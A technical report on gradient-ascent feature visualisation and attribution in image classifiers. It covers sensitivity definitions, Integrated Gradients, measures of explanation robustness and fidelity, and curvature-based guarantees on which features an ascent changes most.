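An ascent in pixels does not hold any concept fixed. Let c(x) be the list of concept strengths in an image, let J be its Jacobian, and suppose the response depends on the image only through these concepts, as F(c). A small pixel step then changes the concepts by approximately

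Δc = η JJᵀ∇F(c)

This has the same form as the earlier formula, with J in place of A, so even plain pixel ascent is a reweighted ascent in terms of concepts. If two concepts depend on overlapping patterns of pixels, raising one raises the other. With equal scales and an overlap of one half, ascent on a response that depends only on stained glass will add half as much tower as stained glass. A viewer could see the tower and wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

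### Two other uses of "sensitivity"

"Sensitivity" has a different meaning in work on heatmaps, where it refers to conditions that an explanation should satisfy. The best-known conditions come from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced a method called Integrated Gradients. The method divides credit for a prediction among the input values, relative to a neutral baseline such as a black image. The paper's axiom Sensitivity(a) requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one value and produce different outputs, that value receive some credit. Sensitivity(b) requires that a value receive no credit if the model's output does not depend on it.

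The input gradient, which measures sensitivity in the ordinary sense, fails Sensitivity(a). Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output changes by 1, but the gradient at the input is 0. Integrated Gradients instead averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies it by the change in x. Here the average is 0.5 and the change is 2, so x receives a credit of 1. In general, the credits add up to the total change in output, a property called completeness.

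Gradient ascent starting at 2 would not move. This correctly indicates that a small change would have no effect on the output, but it is misleading as an explanation of why the output is 1.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the same difference with two investments, x₁ and x₂, that grow to a capital of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An extra dollar adds 10 dollars to the capital if invested in x₂, but only 1.05 dollars if invested in x₁. Gradient ascent follows this kind of sensitivity. But if someone has put 100,000 dollars into x₁ and 1,000 into x₂, then x₁ has contributed 105,000 dollars and x₂ only 10,000. Sensitivity and contribution also have different units, as *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out, because sensitivity is output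 per unit of input and a contribution is an amount of output. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) concludes for this reason that plain gradients are unsuitable for dividing up credit.

Credits have one practical advantage over raw gradients, which change when an input is rescaled. According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), Integrated Gradients gives the same credits if one stretches the scale of an input and adjusts the model to match. The input's distance from the baseline grows by the same factor that the gradient shrinks, so their product stays the same. However, the credits depend on a baseline that someone has to choose.

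Sensitivity-n, from Ancona and colleagues, is a stricter condition on credits. For every group of n input values, the credits must add up to the change in output from setting those values to zero. When n is the total number of inputs, this is completeness with a baseline of zero. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they study, including Integrated Gradients, satisfy the condition for all n only when the model behaves linearly, because one number per input cannot represent how inputs interact. This result limits what heatmaps can show but has no direct bearing on where an ascent goes.

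Some researchers also use "sensitivity" to mean how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, as Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) report in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*. This report calls that property of the explanation "explanation robustness". A model can be highly sensitive to a feature whether or not its explanations are stable.

### Two precise versions of the claim

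Once sensitivity is defined, the statement that gradient ascent mainly changes the most sensitive features can be made exact in at least two ways, neither of which is an established standard. Let the features be a fixed list of n directions of length 1, at right angles to one another, that together span the input space. Individual pixel values are one example. Let s_i be the sensitivity to feature i under some stated definition, let d_i be the displacement along that feature, and let T be the set of k features with the highest sensitivity.

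The first version says that almost all of the squared displacement falls on the top k features:

(sum of d_i² over T) / (sum of d_i² over all features) ≥ 1 − ε

The left-hand side is the *top-k share*, and ε is the fraction that one is willing to tolerate elsewhere. The second version compares the order of the displacements with the order of the sensitivities:

if s_i > s_j, then |d_i| ≥ |d_j|, for every pair of features

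Neither version implies the other. After a single plain step in pixels, the order of the displacements exactly matches the order of the partial derivatives. But if all 150,528 partial derivatives in a colour photograph are about equal in size, the top 1,000 features account for only 0.7% of the squared displacement. If three features have sensitivities 3, 2 and 1 and displacements 10, 1 and 2, the top feature accounts for 95% of the squared displacement, but the other two are in the wrong order.

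The top-k share is closer to what people mean by "mainly", and errors among features that hardly matter have little effect on it. But it becomes trivial if k is large enough. A displacement in a random direction would have, on average, k/n of its squared length on the top k features, so a result is meaningful only if the share is well above k/n. The order version doesn't require choosing k, but with thousands of pixels, a single swapped pair is enough to make it false. A rank correlation would be a less strict alternative.

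Either version must also specify the networks and starting images it covers, the step size and number of steps, any regulariser, and the point at which sensitivity is measured. In the example with f = 2x₁ + x₂², the displacement after three steps was (1.5, 1.9). If we rank the inputs by their derivatives at the start, the order is wrong and the top input accounts for 38% of the squared displacement. If we use the derivatives at the end, the order is right and the top input accounts for 62%.

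A plain ascent's displacement is exactly the average gradient over the points from which it took its steps, multiplied by the step size and the number of steps. Ranking features by that average may seem fairer, but it would give the same order as ranking them by displacement for every network.

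## What could it mean for such an explanation to be robust?

Both versions of the claim describe a single run. A true statement about one run would be of little use if a slightly different photograph or random seed gave a quite different displacement, because nobody could tell whether the statement also held for the next run. An explanation is robust if it changes little when something that should not matter changes. This differs from model robustness, which concerns the model's output. A classifier can give two nearly identical photographs almost the same score even though their explanations are very different.

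### What may vary

| What changes | Should the explanation stay the same? |
|---|---|
| The input, slightly | Yes, if the model treats both inputs alike |
| The random start | Yes, if the unit responds to only one kind of pattern |
| The step size, with the number of steps adjusted to match | Yes, nearly |
| The number of steps | Its size may change, but the order of the features should not |
| The regulariser | Only the parts that come from the model |
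| The model's weights | Only if the unit's behaviour stays the same |

*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives two reasons to want similar explanations for similar inputs. First, an explanation that is valid for one input should remain roughly valid for nearby inputs. Second, people may want to use the explanation to predict how the model will treat those nearby inputs, which they cannot do if the explanation changes too quickly from one input to the next.

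A unit can respond to several kinds of image, and then different starts may lead to different, equally accurate pictures. Variation between starts is therefore not necessarily a defect, even when the ascent begins from arbitrarily chosen noise. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) uses this by starting from different average images, and shows four "facets" for a single class score. According to *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019), Engstrom and colleagues found that the final picture depends much less on the starting image in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones.

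One can report how much explanations vary instead of requiring them to be identical. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Mao and colleagues, 2022) does this for heatmaps by adding noise to the input many times, computing a heatmap each time, and giving a confidence interval for each pixel's median score. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, because a continuous score is equally likely to fall above or below its median. With ten independent runs, for example, the median lies between the lowest and highest scores with 99.8% probability. The same calculation would work for each pixel of a displacement.

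Smaller steps follow the gradient more closely along nearly the same path, while taking fewer steps ends the path sooner. In the example f = 2x₁ + x₂², replacing the three steps with six of half the size changes the displacement from (1.5, 1.9) to (1.5, 2.25), which keeps the features in the same order. Stopping after the first of the original steps reverses the order.

Changing the regulariser changes the problem that gradient ascent is solving. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that different regularisers lead to significantly different images, because they effectively change the search space. Even features that appear under every regulariser may reflect the regularisers' shared bias, since most of them favour smooth images. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports that regularisation makes the images from standard networks more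 attractive without revealing consistent concepts.

Of the items in the table, only the weights should often affect the explanation. An explanation that looked the same after someone replaced a network's weights with random numbers could hardly be an explanation of that network. Subhash and colleagues review work in which some heatmaps barely changed when researchers chose different neurons to explain, while images made by maximising a response did change. But *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes that explanations should change smoothly under small changes, including model updates. These two requirements are compatible if we compare the change in the explanation with the change in the model's behaviour. We also need to name the explanation method, because *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that how stable a network architecture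 appears during fine-tuning depends critically on the method, even when the models predict equally well.

### Two measures of stability

Let Φ(x) be the explanation for input x, written as a list of numbers. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure its stability by the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within distance ε of x

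This is a local Lipschitz constant. They restrict it to a neighbourhood because very different inputs need not have the same explanation. They can't calculate the maximum exactly, so they search for it with a limited number of trials. For data such as categories, where small continuous changes make little sense, they compare only real examples that lie close together. On a photograph of a bull mastiff, the search found an almost indistinguishable image to which a ResNet gave nearly the same probability, 0.7307 instead of 0.7308, but whose gradient heatmap was very different.

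Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, do not divide by the distance. Their measure, max-sensitivity, is

M(x, r) = max ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖, over all x′ within distance r of x

If L is measured over the same neighbourhood, M is at most r times L. The difference between L and M matters for networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The gradient of a single ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 as its input passes 0. With r = 0.1, L is 100 at x = 0.01, because an explanation that differs by 1 is 0.01 away, and 1,000 at x = 0.001. M is 1 at both points. Max-sensitivity is therefore easier to estimate, but it can be the same whether the explanation changes right beside x or at the edge of the neighbourhood.

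Neither measure has a single ideal value, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use theirs only to compare methods. Both measures describe the worst case, so one unusual neighbour can determine the result. Subhash and colleagues list an average over the neighbourhood as an alternative.

### Measuring the distance between pictures

These measures were designed for heatmaps, which have one score per input value. For an explanation made by gradient ascent, we have to decide whether Φ is the final image or the displacement. If the ascent changes two slightly different photographs in exactly the same way, the displacements are identical, but the final images differ by as much as the photographs did.

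Choosing the distance is harder. Ordinary pixel distance can be large between pictures that look the same to a person. For example, moving a picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The pixel distance is then as large as it can be, although a viewer still sees the same stripes. Conversely, adversarial examples show that two images can be very close in pixel distance and still produce very different responses.

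Subhash and colleagues collect several other ways to compare explanations, including rank correlation, the overlap between the top k features, and structural similarity, which compares average brightness, contrast and shared structure. For displacements, cosine similarity is a natural choice. It is 1 for two displacements in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. It ignores their length, which depends heavily on the step size and number of steps, but it would still penalise the shifted stripes. One could instead compare the activity that the two pictures cause inside the network, but the pictures might then count as similar even if a person saw no resemblance.

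Some measures for heatmaps do not transfer to displacements. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) rescales the scores in each explanation to add up to 1 and then compares them as if they were probabilities. A displacement has negative values wherever the ascent darkened a pixel, so its values may add up to 0, which would make this rescaling impossible. Taking absolute values would solve that problem but discard the difference between brightening and darkening.

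### How ascent spreads or merges nearby starts

For plain ascent, we can calculate how a small change in the start affects the result. Let H(x) be the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the response, which describes how the input gradient changes as the input moves. If two starts differ by a small amount δ, their gradients differ by about H(x(0))δ. After one step, the gap between the two images is therefore about (I + ηH(x(0)))δ, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves δ unchanged. Each later step multiplies the gap in the same way, so the derivative of the final image with respect to the start is

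∂x(K)/∂x(0) = (I + ηH(x(K−1))) ⋯ (I + ηH(x(1))) (I + ηH(x(0)))

We subtract I for the displacement. The table shows the result for ten steps of size 0.1 when the gap lies along a direction of constant curvature, with gaps given as multiples of the starting gap.

| Curvature | Factor per step | Gap between final images | Gap between displacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 58 | 57 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
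| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −5 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 |
| −25 | −1.5 | 58 | 57 |

With positive curvature, the slope gets steeper as the ascent climbs, so the image that is ahead moves further ahead. With negative curvature, the images approach the same peak. In the last row, the steps are too long for such a narrow peak, and each one overshoots it by more than the one before.

*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) gives general bounds of this kind. It studies how training data affect a network's weights, but the mathematics applies to any gradient steps. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, one step multiplies a gap by at most 1 + ηβ. If the function is also concave, meaning it never curves upwards, the gap does not grow as long as η is at most 2/β. The paper states this for descent on convex functions, which is equivalent to ascent on concave ones. With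 a slightly stronger condition on the curvature and small enough steps, the gap shrinks at every step.

Robustness alone isn't enough. If a function has a single peak, an ascent that runs for long enough with suitable steps reaches that peak from every start, so the final image is perfectly robust to changes in the input. This is ideal for an ascent from noise, because the picture is meant to describe the unit in general. If the ascent starts from a photograph, though, the final image contains no information about the photograph. The displacement still depends on the photograph, but only because it is the difference between the photograph and the peak.

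The factor of 58 is a worst case for curvatures between −5 and 5. The gap grows that much only if it lies along a direction of curvature 5 at every step, and a random change to 150,528 pixel values would lie mostly in other directions. For ReLU networks, the formula can instead underestimate how much the gap grows. Such a network can compute f = |x|, whose second derivative is 0 everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. Starts at −0.01 and 0.01 move in opposite directions and reach −1.01 and 1.01 after ten steps of size 0.1. The gap grows 101 times, although the formula gives a factor of 1 on either side of the kink.

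Fixing the length of each step limits how much two displacements can differ, whatever the curvature. Satkiewicz and colleagues take five steps of length 20 in their experiments, so no displacement can be longer than 100 and no two can differ by more than 200.

### A bound from curvature

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, prove a bound for the gradient, which determines the first step of the ascent. They rescale it to length 1, so only its direction matters, and call the result n(x). Images that give the same response form a surface, and the gradient is at right angles to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a small move along it can change the gradient's direction a lot.

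For two images x and x′ on the same surface in a small neighbourhood, the theorem states that

‖n(x) − n(x′)‖ ≤ λ d(x, x′) ≤ βC d(x, x′)

λ is the surface's largest curvature in the neighbourhood, and d is the length of the shortest path between the images along the surface. C is a constant that depends on the network's weights, and β describes how sharply its units switch on. The theorem assumes that the gradient's length stays above some fixed positive value and that the network uses softplus units, which are smooth versions of ReLUs that approach them as β grows.

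In two dimensions, the surface is a curve. If it is a circle of radius 2, moving 0.1 along it changes the direction of the gradient by at most 0.05. If the radius is 0.05, two images 0.1 apart can lie on opposite sides of the circle and have opposite gradients. The path along the curve is also longer than the straight line between the images, and on a complicated surface it can be much longer. The bound can then allow two images that are close in pixels to have very different explanations.

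The bound compares only images with equal responses, whereas gradient ascent moves to images with higher ones. But the proof also shows that the size of the Hessian is at most β times another constant, C′. Combined with the result from Hardt and colleagues, this means that K steps of plain ascent on a softplus network can multiply a small gap by at most (1 + ηβC′)ᴷ. This guarantee is probably useless for a deep network, because C′ involves products of the sizes of many weight matrices. For a true ReLU network, β is infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing.

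Dombrowski and colleagues also compute explanations with a small β, typically around 1, while leaving the classifier unchanged. This makes the explanations more stable, but strictly speaking they explain a smoother network than the one that makes the predictions.

### Settings that the user chooses

*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) measured how much seven heatmap methods depend on settings that users choose by habit or trial and error. The method most relevant to gradient ascent is Meaningful Perturbation, which also improves an image-sized result step by step. It searches for the smallest blurred area that brings a class score close to zero, and the user must decide when to stop.

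For an ordinary ResNet-50, the heatmap changed dramatically when the number of steps changed from the standard 300 to 10, 150 or 450. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the heatmaps were 1.4 times as similar to one another, and the runs settled within about 10 steps. Changing the random seed also changed the heatmaps, but again less so for adversarially trained networks.

Bansal and colleagues then tested whether these differences affected accuracy. One test adds pixels to a blank image, starting with the ones the heatmap ranks highest, and measures how quickly the class probability rises. The average score varied 74 times as much with the number of steps as with the random seed, and 16.6 times as much with the blur radius. These ratios probably understate how much the seed matters for a single image, because the researchers averaged the scores over 1,735 images before comparing settings.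 Averaging would largely cancel out random differences between runs, but not the effect of stopping early. The researchers also warn that average scores hide the instability of individual explanations.

These experiments did not involve feature visualisations, but they give good reason to report the number of steps and to try several values. If someone tries several settings and reports only the clearest picture, the explanation depends on a choice that readers cannot see.

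### Same behaviour, same picture

Robustness to changes in the weights requires a way to decide when two units count as the same. Geirhos and colleagues use behaviour on relevant test data, which for an image classifier would normally be photographs. They define a visualisation method as unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualisation without changing its behaviour on those data. However, their formula for this definition describes a different failure. If m(u) is the visualisation of unit u, then m is unreliable under the formula when two units u and v have m(u) = m(v) but behave differently.

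The verbal definition concerns units that behave alike but have different pictures. This is a failure of robustness, because the picture depends on something other than behaviour. The formula instead concerns units that behave differently but have the same picture, which therefore lacks the information needed to tell them apart.

A method can have either fault without the other. One that produced a grey square for every unit would satisfy the verbal definition of reliability but fail the formula whenever two units behaved differently. One that printed all the weights used to compute a unit's response would satisfy the formula, since units with the same weights behave the same way, but fail the verbal definition, because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues construct examples of both faults. Besides altering pictures without altering behaviour,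 they give all the units in a layer nearly identical pictures, although the units still respond differently to photographs.

Neither condition is reasonable in its strict form. Any summary simple enough to be useful will be the same for some units that differ slightly, so almost no useful method would satisfy the formula. The verbal definition depends on which data count as relevant. Two units may respond identically to all photographs but differently to synthetic images, and a method that searches all possible images might correctly produce two different pictures. A practical definition would require similar pictures for units with similar behaviour and clearly different pictures for units with very different behaviour, and it would specify the images on which to compare behaviour.

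### Why robustness needs a second condition

The grey square has a counterpart for inputs. An explanation that is the same for every photograph has a max-sensitivity of 0, the best possible score, as Yeh and colleagues point out. They therefore pair max-sensitivity with *infidelity*, which tests whether the explanation predicts how the response changes when the input changes:

INFD(x) = E[(p · Φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − p)))²]

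Here p is a random change to the input, p · Φ(x) is the effect the explanation predicts, and the remaining term is the actual effect. Lower scores are better, and a constant explanation will usually score badly.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes explicit in its version of the formula that someone has to choose the distribution of p. Yeh and colleagues prove that the best explanation approaches the input gradient for tiny changes to one pixel at a time. For larger changes, the gradient may do poorly. In the example f = 2x₁ + x₂², if only x₂ changes, the gradient's squared error is p⁴, which is 0.0001 for a change of 0.1 and 16 for a change of 2.

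A displacement creates a further problem because it measures movement in the input, not output per unit of input. For f = 3x₁ + x₂, ten steps of size 0.1 give a displacement of (3, 1), which equals the gradient and has an infidelity of 0. Five steps give (1.5, 0.5), which points in the right direction but predicts only half of every change. Before scoring a displacement for infidelity, one should multiply it by the single number that makes its predictions most accurate, because otherwise the score partly depends on how long the ascent ran. Satkiewicz and colleagues use both infidelity and max-sensitivity to score displacements.

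Robustness and fidelity do not always conflict. Yeh and colleagues smoothed explanations by averaging them over noisy copies of the input. For gradients on handwritten digits, this reduced max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet photographs, where they multiplied the gradients by the input, max-sensitivity fell from 1.16 to 0.59, but infidelity only from 0.25 to 0.24. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that the real conflict is between fidelity at a single point and average fidelity over a neighbourhood.

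Smoothing can also hide differences between models. Bansal and colleagues found that averaging over a larger number of noisy copies made the heatmaps of an ordinary ResNet-50 look more like the unsmoothed heatmaps of an adversarially trained one. A viewer could easily conclude that the two networks work in similar ways.

Yeh and colleagues also tested infidelity by asking 16 people to judge whether a model relied on an image or on the caption beside it. The participants were right 88% of the time with the explanation that minimised infidelity, and 47% to 53% of the time with three standard explanations, about what guessing would give. The researchers had defined p as removing the left or right half of the input, and the image and caption each filled one half. So the result supports infidelity as a measure when we already know which changes matter, but not necessarily otherwise.

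How the two conditions are combined matters. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* adds them in a weighted "Trust Score". With equal weights, a constant explanation scores 0.5 for its perfect robustness even if its fidelity is 0. Subhash and colleagues instead recommend making explanations as robust as possible subject to a minimum level of faithfulness, which would exclude the constant explanation.

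For gradient ascent, the top-k share could serve as the second condition. An explanation would then be robust if displacements from nearby photographs had a high cosine similarity and each displacement fell mainly on the features with the highest model sensitivity at its own photograph. A linear unit satisfies both conditions. But if two nearby photographs share no top k features, and both displacements have a top-k share of at least 95%, their cosine similarity cannot exceed 0.44. An ascent method could meet a stricter standard of robustness there only by putting more of the displacement on features with lower model sensitivity.

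Whether to accept an unstable explanation in such a case depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that someone debugging a model may want to see everything that influences it, including unstable artefacts. Someone who wants to learn about the subject of the photographs may prefer an explanation that keeps only what the model uses consistently, even if that makes the explanation more stable than the model.

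## When does gradient ascent provably change the most sensitive features most?

The claim that gradient ascent changes the most sensitive features most is easiest to prove for a linear function, because its input gradient is the same everywhere. If each feature is a single input value, and its sensitivity is the size of its partial derivative at the starting image, then one step on a linear function changes a more sensitive input at least as much as a less sensitive one. Whether the most sensitive inputs account for most of the total change depends on how one limits the step and on how many inputs have low sensitivity. Over many steps on a curved function, an input that was less sensitive at the starting image can change more than one that was more sensitive there.

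### One step on a linear function

Let g be the input gradient, and let v be the step that raises the response most within a size limit. The limits compared earlier for the gradient (3, 1) are called L1 (the sum of the absolute changes), L2 (ordinary distance) and L∞ (the largest change to any one input). All three are Lp norms, which raise each absolute change to the power p, add the results and take the p-th root.

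Balda and colleagues derive the best step for this family, and so do Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*. Each input moves in the direction that raises the response, by an amount that follows

|v_i| ∝ |g_i|^(1/(p − 1))

By Hölder's inequality, the rise in the response, g · v, is at most ‖g‖_q ‖v‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. It equals this bound only when |v_i|^p is proportional to |g_i|^q, and solving for |v_i| gives the formula.

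For p = 2 the exponent is 1, so each input moves in proportion to its derivative. As p grows the exponent falls towards 0, and under an L∞ limit every input with a non-zero derivative moves by the same amount. As p falls towards 1 the exponent grows without limit, and under an L1 limit only the most sensitive input moves. (If several inputs tie for first place, any division of the step between them is equally good.)

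The exponent is never negative, so the order version of the claim holds for a single step under all of these limits. Under L∞ it holds only trivially, because all the inputs change by the same amount.

Elliott, Law and Russell (2019) point out in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* that if an image and its altered version lie on the same linear piece of the network, the smallest change, measured by L2 distance, that brings a class score to some target is a multiple of the gradient. On a linear piece, plain gradient ascent with an L2 step therefore produces the same picture, up to scale, as a search for the nearest adversarial example.

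Every step of gradient ascent on a linear function is the same, so the pixels' changes stay in proportion to their derivatives until a pixel reaches the end of its range. Suppose two pixels start at 0.5, cannot exceed 1, and have derivatives of 10 and 0.2. When the first reaches 1, the second has moved by only 0.01. If the ascent runs 50 times as long, the second also reaches 1, and both have moved by 0.5. A long enough ascent on a linear score pushes every pixel with a nonzero derivative to black or white, and how far each pixel moves then depends on where it started.

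### Many weak inputs can outweigh a strong one

Suppose that one input has a derivative of 10 and another 10,000 inputs have derivatives of 0.2. The first is 50 times as sensitive as any other. Under an L2 limit its share of the squared displacement is

10² / (10² + 10,000 × 0.2²) = 100 / 500 = 20%

The order is right, but most of the change goes to inputs other than the most sensitive one. With 150,527 weak inputs, which would bring the total to that of a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph, the most sensitive input's share of the change would be 1.6%. The answer is completely different under a different limit.

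| Limit on the step | Each input moves in proportion to | Share on the strongest input |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | (only the strongest moves) | 100% |
| Lp with p = 1.5 | the square of its derivative | 99.8% |
| L2 | its derivative | 20% |
| L∞ | (all move equally) | 0.01% |

For a linear function and plain ascent, the top-k share is the sum of the k largest squared derivatives divided by the sum of all the squared derivatives. The first version of the claim is therefore true exactly when the gradient is already concentrated on a few inputs. That concentration depends on the network and the image, not on the ascent.

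This behavior is arguably correct. On a linear function, an input's share of the squared displacement equals its share of the rise in the response, so the weak inputs together produce 80% of the rise. We can also treat the weak inputs as one feature, the direction that raises all 10,000 equally. Scaled to length 1, this direction has a rate of 0.2 × 100 = 20, twice that of the strong input. It is then the more sensitive of the two features and receives 80% of the squared displacement, so the failure occurs only if we define features as single pixels.

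Something similar happens with real images. Elliott and colleagues report that the smallest edits that stop a classifier recognising a bird are spread over the image rather than confined to the bird. One explanation they consider is the same adding up of many small changes, which also affects linear classifiers. The other is that some changes grow exponentially as they pass through the layers of a deep network.

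### A guarantee for short paths

A curved function behaves like a linear one over a short enough distance, which is enough for a proof about many steps. Suppose that, within a distance R of the starting image, the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, and that the ascent never leaves this region. After K plain steps of constant size η, the displacement d is, as before, ηK times the average gradient over the points from which the ascent took its steps. Each of those gradients differs from the first one, g, by at most βR, so their average does too:

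‖d/(ηK) − g‖ / ‖g‖ ≤ βR / ‖g‖

If the right-hand side, ρ, is 0.1, the displacement equals the initial gradient times ηK, with a relative error of at most 10%. The same argument applies if the step size varies, because the displacement is then a weighted average of the gradients. But the proof holds only if every step follows the plain gradient, so it does not cover Adam, which rescales each coordinate separately. For ascent on frequency components, the proof applies in those coordinates and guarantees closeness to the reweighted gradient instead of the pixel gradient.

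We can also find how ρ depends on the settings. At a distance r from the start, the gradient is no longer than ‖g‖ + βr. Adding up the steps with this limit gives

ρ ≤ (1 + ηβ)^(K − 1) − 1

For one step this is 0, as it should be. To keep ρ below 0.1 over ten steps, ηβ must be at most about 0.01.

From ρ one can work out what happens to the top-k share. A relative error of ρ can turn the displacement away from g by an angle of at most arcsin ρ. If the fraction of g's squared length outside the top k features is ε₀, then

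top-k share of the displacement ≥ cos²(arcsin √ε₀ + arcsin ρ)

as long as the two angles add up to no more than 90 degrees. If the top k features hold 95% of the initial gradient, they hold at least 90% of the displacement when ρ = 0.1, but the guarantee drops to 54% when ρ = 0.5. If they hold only 20% of the initial gradient, as in the example with 10,000 weak inputs, a short path preserves that failure.

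The order version is much harder to guarantee. The error could fall entirely on two inputs and push them in opposite directions, so a pair is certain to keep its order only if their derivatives differ by at least √2 ρ‖g‖. In a photograph with 150,528 values, a typical derivative is about ‖g‖/388. To guarantee that a typical value moves further than a value half as sensitive, ρ must be below 0.001.

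### How short the path must be

The bound is useful only if R is small compared with ‖g‖/β. The inverse ratio, β/‖g‖, corresponds directly to what Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues call *normalised curvature* in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022), which is the size of the Hessian divided by the size of the gradient. This measure is appropriate here because multiplying a function by ten changes neither its normalised curvature nor the direction of ascent. They prove that if the normalised curvature is nowhere above δ, the relative change in the gradient over a distance r is at most rδ exp(rδ), or roughly rδ when rδ is small. Their result compares the gradients at two points, and the averaging argument extends it to a whole ascent.

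They also measured normalised curvature for several versions of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The table below shows three of these versions. Its third column is 0.1 divided by the average curvature.

| Training method | Average normalised curvature | Distance for a relative error of about 10% | Accuracy after an adversarial change of length 0.1 |
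|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 270.9 | 0.0004 | 38% |
| Adversarial | 63.8 | 0.0016 | 65% |
| Penalties on curvature and gradient size | 25.3 | 0.0040 | 63% |

All three networks are right on about 77% of unaltered images. A change of length 0.1 halves the standard network's accuracy, so paths of that length are of interest, but they are about 270 times too long for a 10% guarantee. Even for the network in the last row, ρ would be about 2.5 at that distance, a relative error of 250%, which is too large to guarantee anything. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one value by one brightness level out of 255 moves the image by 0.004, ten times the distance that the 10% guarantee allows for the standard network.

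These distances are rough. The measurements are averages for the training loss over test images, but a proof requires the largest value for a particular unit along a particular path. Using that value would make the distances shorter. On the other hand, the size of the Hessian measures how fast the gradient changes in the direction where it changes fastest, and an ascent may not go that way. Srinivas and colleagues also measured the change in the gradient directly, by adding random noise of lengths between 0.001 and 0.1 to images. The changes closely followed the trend of the bound, and gradients of the low-curvature networks were about ten times as stable as those of standard ones.

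Measuring the Hessian at one point cannot show how far from that point the value stays representative. *The Curvature Rate λ* (Poschl, 2025) proposes measuring how fast derivatives grow from one order to the next instead. For sin(10x), each derivative can be ten times as large as the one before. This growth rate could in principle help determine how far from a point an approximation stays accurate, but the paper's experiments used simple formulas, a two-dimensional toy dataset and handwritten digits.

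Using few steps does not make a path short either. Satkiewicz and colleagues take five steps, but each has a length of 20.

### Why ReLU kinks break the assumption

The bound assumes that the gradient changes gradually, which isn't true in a ReLU network. Such a network divides the input space into cells. Within each cell, the same ReLUs are switched on, so the response is exactly linear. At the border between two cells, at least one ReLU switches on or off, and the gradient can jump.

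An ascent that stays within one cell satisfies the guarantee with an error of 0. Once it crosses a border, no finite β works. This can happen with little warning, as with the function f = 4 min(a, 0.3) + b, which a network with one ReLU can compute. Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the first step crosses the border at a = 0.3 and reaches (0.4, 0.1). After that, the derivative with respect to a is 0, so only b changes. The two displacements are equal after four steps, and b's is larger after five.

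As with |x|, the problem does not show up in second derivatives. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) shows that when every part of a network is locally linear, the part of the input Hessian that comes from the network's own layers is zero inside each cell. The rest comes from the loss function at the output. A class score involves no loss function, so measuring its Hessian would wrongly suggest that β is 0. This is presumably why Srinivas and colleagues used a close, smooth approximation of the ReLU in their standard network, so that its curvature was well defined.

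One can repair the proof by bounding the total size of the jumps in the gradient along the path. If this total is at most J, every gradient on the path is within J of the first, and the relative error is at most J/‖g‖. Many crossings are harmless if each one changes the gradient only a little. But nobody has a good general way to bound J for a trained network without following the path. Roth and colleagues call extending their theorem across cell borders "highly nontrivial", because a crossing's effect depends heavily on which ReLUs are on and on the exact weights.

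Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define a measure of the density of cells around the data and prove that it is lower in networks that learn low-dimensional features. Roth and colleagues estimated the size of cells by adding noise to an image and counting how many ReLUs stayed in the same state. Adversarial training made the cells around test images significantly larger but had no effect around points drawn at random from the input space. If that holds generally, adversarial training should help an ascent from a photograph more than an ascent from noise, at least at the beginning.

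There are theorems about gradient ascent on untrained networks, and some allow ReLUs, but they address a different question, which is whether gradient steps find a nearby adversarial example. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) considers networks with random weights whose layers get narrower towards the output. For most of these networks and most inputs x with d values, small gradient steps provably find an adversarial example at a distance on the order of ‖x‖/√d. For a photograph with 150,528 values and a typical pixel value of 0.5, ‖x‖/√d is 0.5, or about 0.001 per value when spread evenly. Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, prove that one step is enough for random networks with two layers.

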